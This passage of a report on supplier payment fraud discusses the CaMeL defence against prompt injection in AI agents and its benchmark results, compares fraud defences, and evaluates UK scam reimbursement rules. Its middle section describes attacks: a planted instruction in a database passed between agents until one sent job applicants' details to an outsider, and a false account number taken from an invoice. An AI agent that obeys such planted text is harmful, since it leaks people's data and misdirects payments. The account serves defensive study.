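CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to stop prompt injection without having to recognise it. The design divides an agent's work into three parts:

- A planning model sees the owner's request but none of the documents. It writes a short program that sets out the steps.
- A reading model sees the documents but has no tools. It can only return information, such as the amount on an invoice.
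- Ordinary software runs the program. It labels each piece of information with its source and who may see it, and checks these labels against security rules before every action.

The labels are a version of the capabilities that Hardy proposed for the confused deputy problem in 1988. A planted instruction never reaches the planning model, so it can change a value that the plan uses but not the plan itself, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. The security rules are meant to deal with false values. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who changes a recipient's address, which the software can then refuse to use.

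CaMeL can reliably enforce a rule about who may supply bank details, but somebody has to choose the rule. If the owner says "pay this invoice", the account number has to come from the invoice. A thief can't make the agent send an extra payment, but can supply a false account number for the payment the owner wants. If the rules let the agent take account numbers from invoices, the thief gets the money. Otherwise, the agent has to ask about every new account.

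In Ma and colleagues' comparison, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on groups of agents that pass work to each other. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5.

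In a separate test, CaMeL reduced the share of professional tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. For someone who already uses a strong model, that is a large loss for a small measured gain. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that attackers who adapt have had some success against every leading model tested.

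The few attacks that succeeded were a software version of good-faith relay. In one demonstration, an agent read a database containing a planted instruction and reported to a coordinating agent, which summarised the report and passed it to a third agent to send out. Although each agent had its own CaMeL protection, the third treated everything from the coordinator as if it came from its owner, and sent job applicants' details to an outsider.

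Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass instructions and outside information separately, with the source labels attached. No attacks succeeded after that, and the share of tasks completed fell by about three more percentage points. People could do something similar. An account manager who forwards new bank details could add "I got this by email and haven't checked it", and the clerk would know to call the finance department.

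### Defences against each route

| Defence | Impersonation | Account takeover | Good-faith relay | Attack on a delegated agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a number on file | Strong | Strong | Only if the call reaches the origin | Strong if a person answers from first-hand knowledge | Expert advice |
| Two approvers | Some help if they judge separately | Some help if they judge separately | Weak, since both see a sincere message | Helps if the agent can't pay alone | Hospital studies, mostly of checks that weren't independent |
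| Payee name check | Good if the names differ | Good if the names differ | Good if the names differ | Good if the agent must stop at a mismatch | Regulator's findings, a survey, a vendor's claim |
| Delay and recall | Helps if someone notices in time | Same | Same | Same | 58% of money frozen in selected FBI cases |
| Passkeys and security keys | None | Strong against stolen passwords | Little | Little | Google's own figures |
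| Help-desk identity rules | Strong against callers posing as staff | Close one way in | Little | Little | Expert advice and cases |
| Code words | Good for calls | Good if the word isn't in the mailbox | None | Weak if the agent can read the word | Expert advice |
| Narrow agent permissions | Good if payments to new accounts need approval | Same | Same | Good | Laboratory tests |
| Owner's approval | Partial | Partial | Weak without an independent check | Partial | One simulation with 113 people |
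| Verifiable agent identity | Good against false agents | Weak | None | None if the real agent is deceived | Proposals |
| CaMeL | Only with a rule on bank details | Same | Same | Strong against planted instructions | Laboratory tests |

For the last four defences, the first three columns assume that an agent handles the supplier's request.

### What the checks cost

Each double-check in the children's hospital took 6.4 minutes. At that rate, a company that checked 1,000 payments a month would spend 107 hours on it. If it checked only payments to new or changed accounts, and there were 20 of those (an illustrative figure), it would spend about two hours. Companies therefore have good reason to concentrate on changes of bank details, which almost every version of the supplier fraud depends on.

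Real superiors can weaken a rule as much as thieves do. Doctors had done so by routinely giving the nurses in Hofling's study orders over the telephone. An executive who regularly tells staff to skip the call-back makes it easier for an impostor to ask for the same thing. Junck and colleagues want employers to tell staff that nobody will ever expect them to send money unless several senior people are involved. They also suggest having the bank require further verification of large or unusual transfers. The bank's rule is harder to bypass because an impatient executive can't just order the clerk to ignore it.

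The best evidence on national defences is about who pays after a fraud. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment scams, in which a thief deceives someone into sending money themselves. The sending and receiving firms each pay half of the reimbursement, which is capped at £85,000 per claim. Firms can deduct up to £100, and can refuse a claim if the customer was not careful enough. Sharing the bill gives the receiving firm a reason to look for thieves and money mules among its customers.

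Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the monthly value of APP scams was about 21% lower in the first year of the new rules than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses that victims got back rose from 54% to 65%. Firms with the most fraud beforehand improved the most, which suggests that the rules had some effect.

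The rules may not be the only cause of the improvement. They applied to the whole market at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group. In the same month, Britain also extended its name checks to hundreds more firms, as the country's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) announced, and introduced the power to delay suspicious payments. Frontier left both measures out of its evaluation.

Frontier estimates that payment firms spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. This estimate assumes the policies caused the entire fall in fraud. If they caused less than about 60% to 77% of it, they cost more than the fraud they prevented. Frontier thinks its estimate is conservative, because fraud would probably have grown without the policies.

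Some thieves may have switched to other kinds of payment. Losses from international payment scams, which the rules don't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million. Together these increases exceed the £73 million fall. However, the cryptocurrency losses were already growing before the rules began, and Frontier's main figures include many of them.

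Frontier found more friction for high-risk payments but no clear sign that people were using bank transfers less. It also found no evidence that changes in customer behaviour had affected the amount of reported fraud. These findings don't settle whether guaranteed refunds make people careless, because only 24% of surveyed consumers knew about the policy.

These rules cover individuals, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten staff, so most companies with an accounts department get nothing from them. The $35,000 median loss in Simpson and Moore's data is well below the £85,000 limit, but a firm too large to be covered would have to recover it from the bank, the supplier or an insurer. Junck and colleagues warn that many cyber insurance policies cap payouts for social engineering at a lower amount than for other losses.
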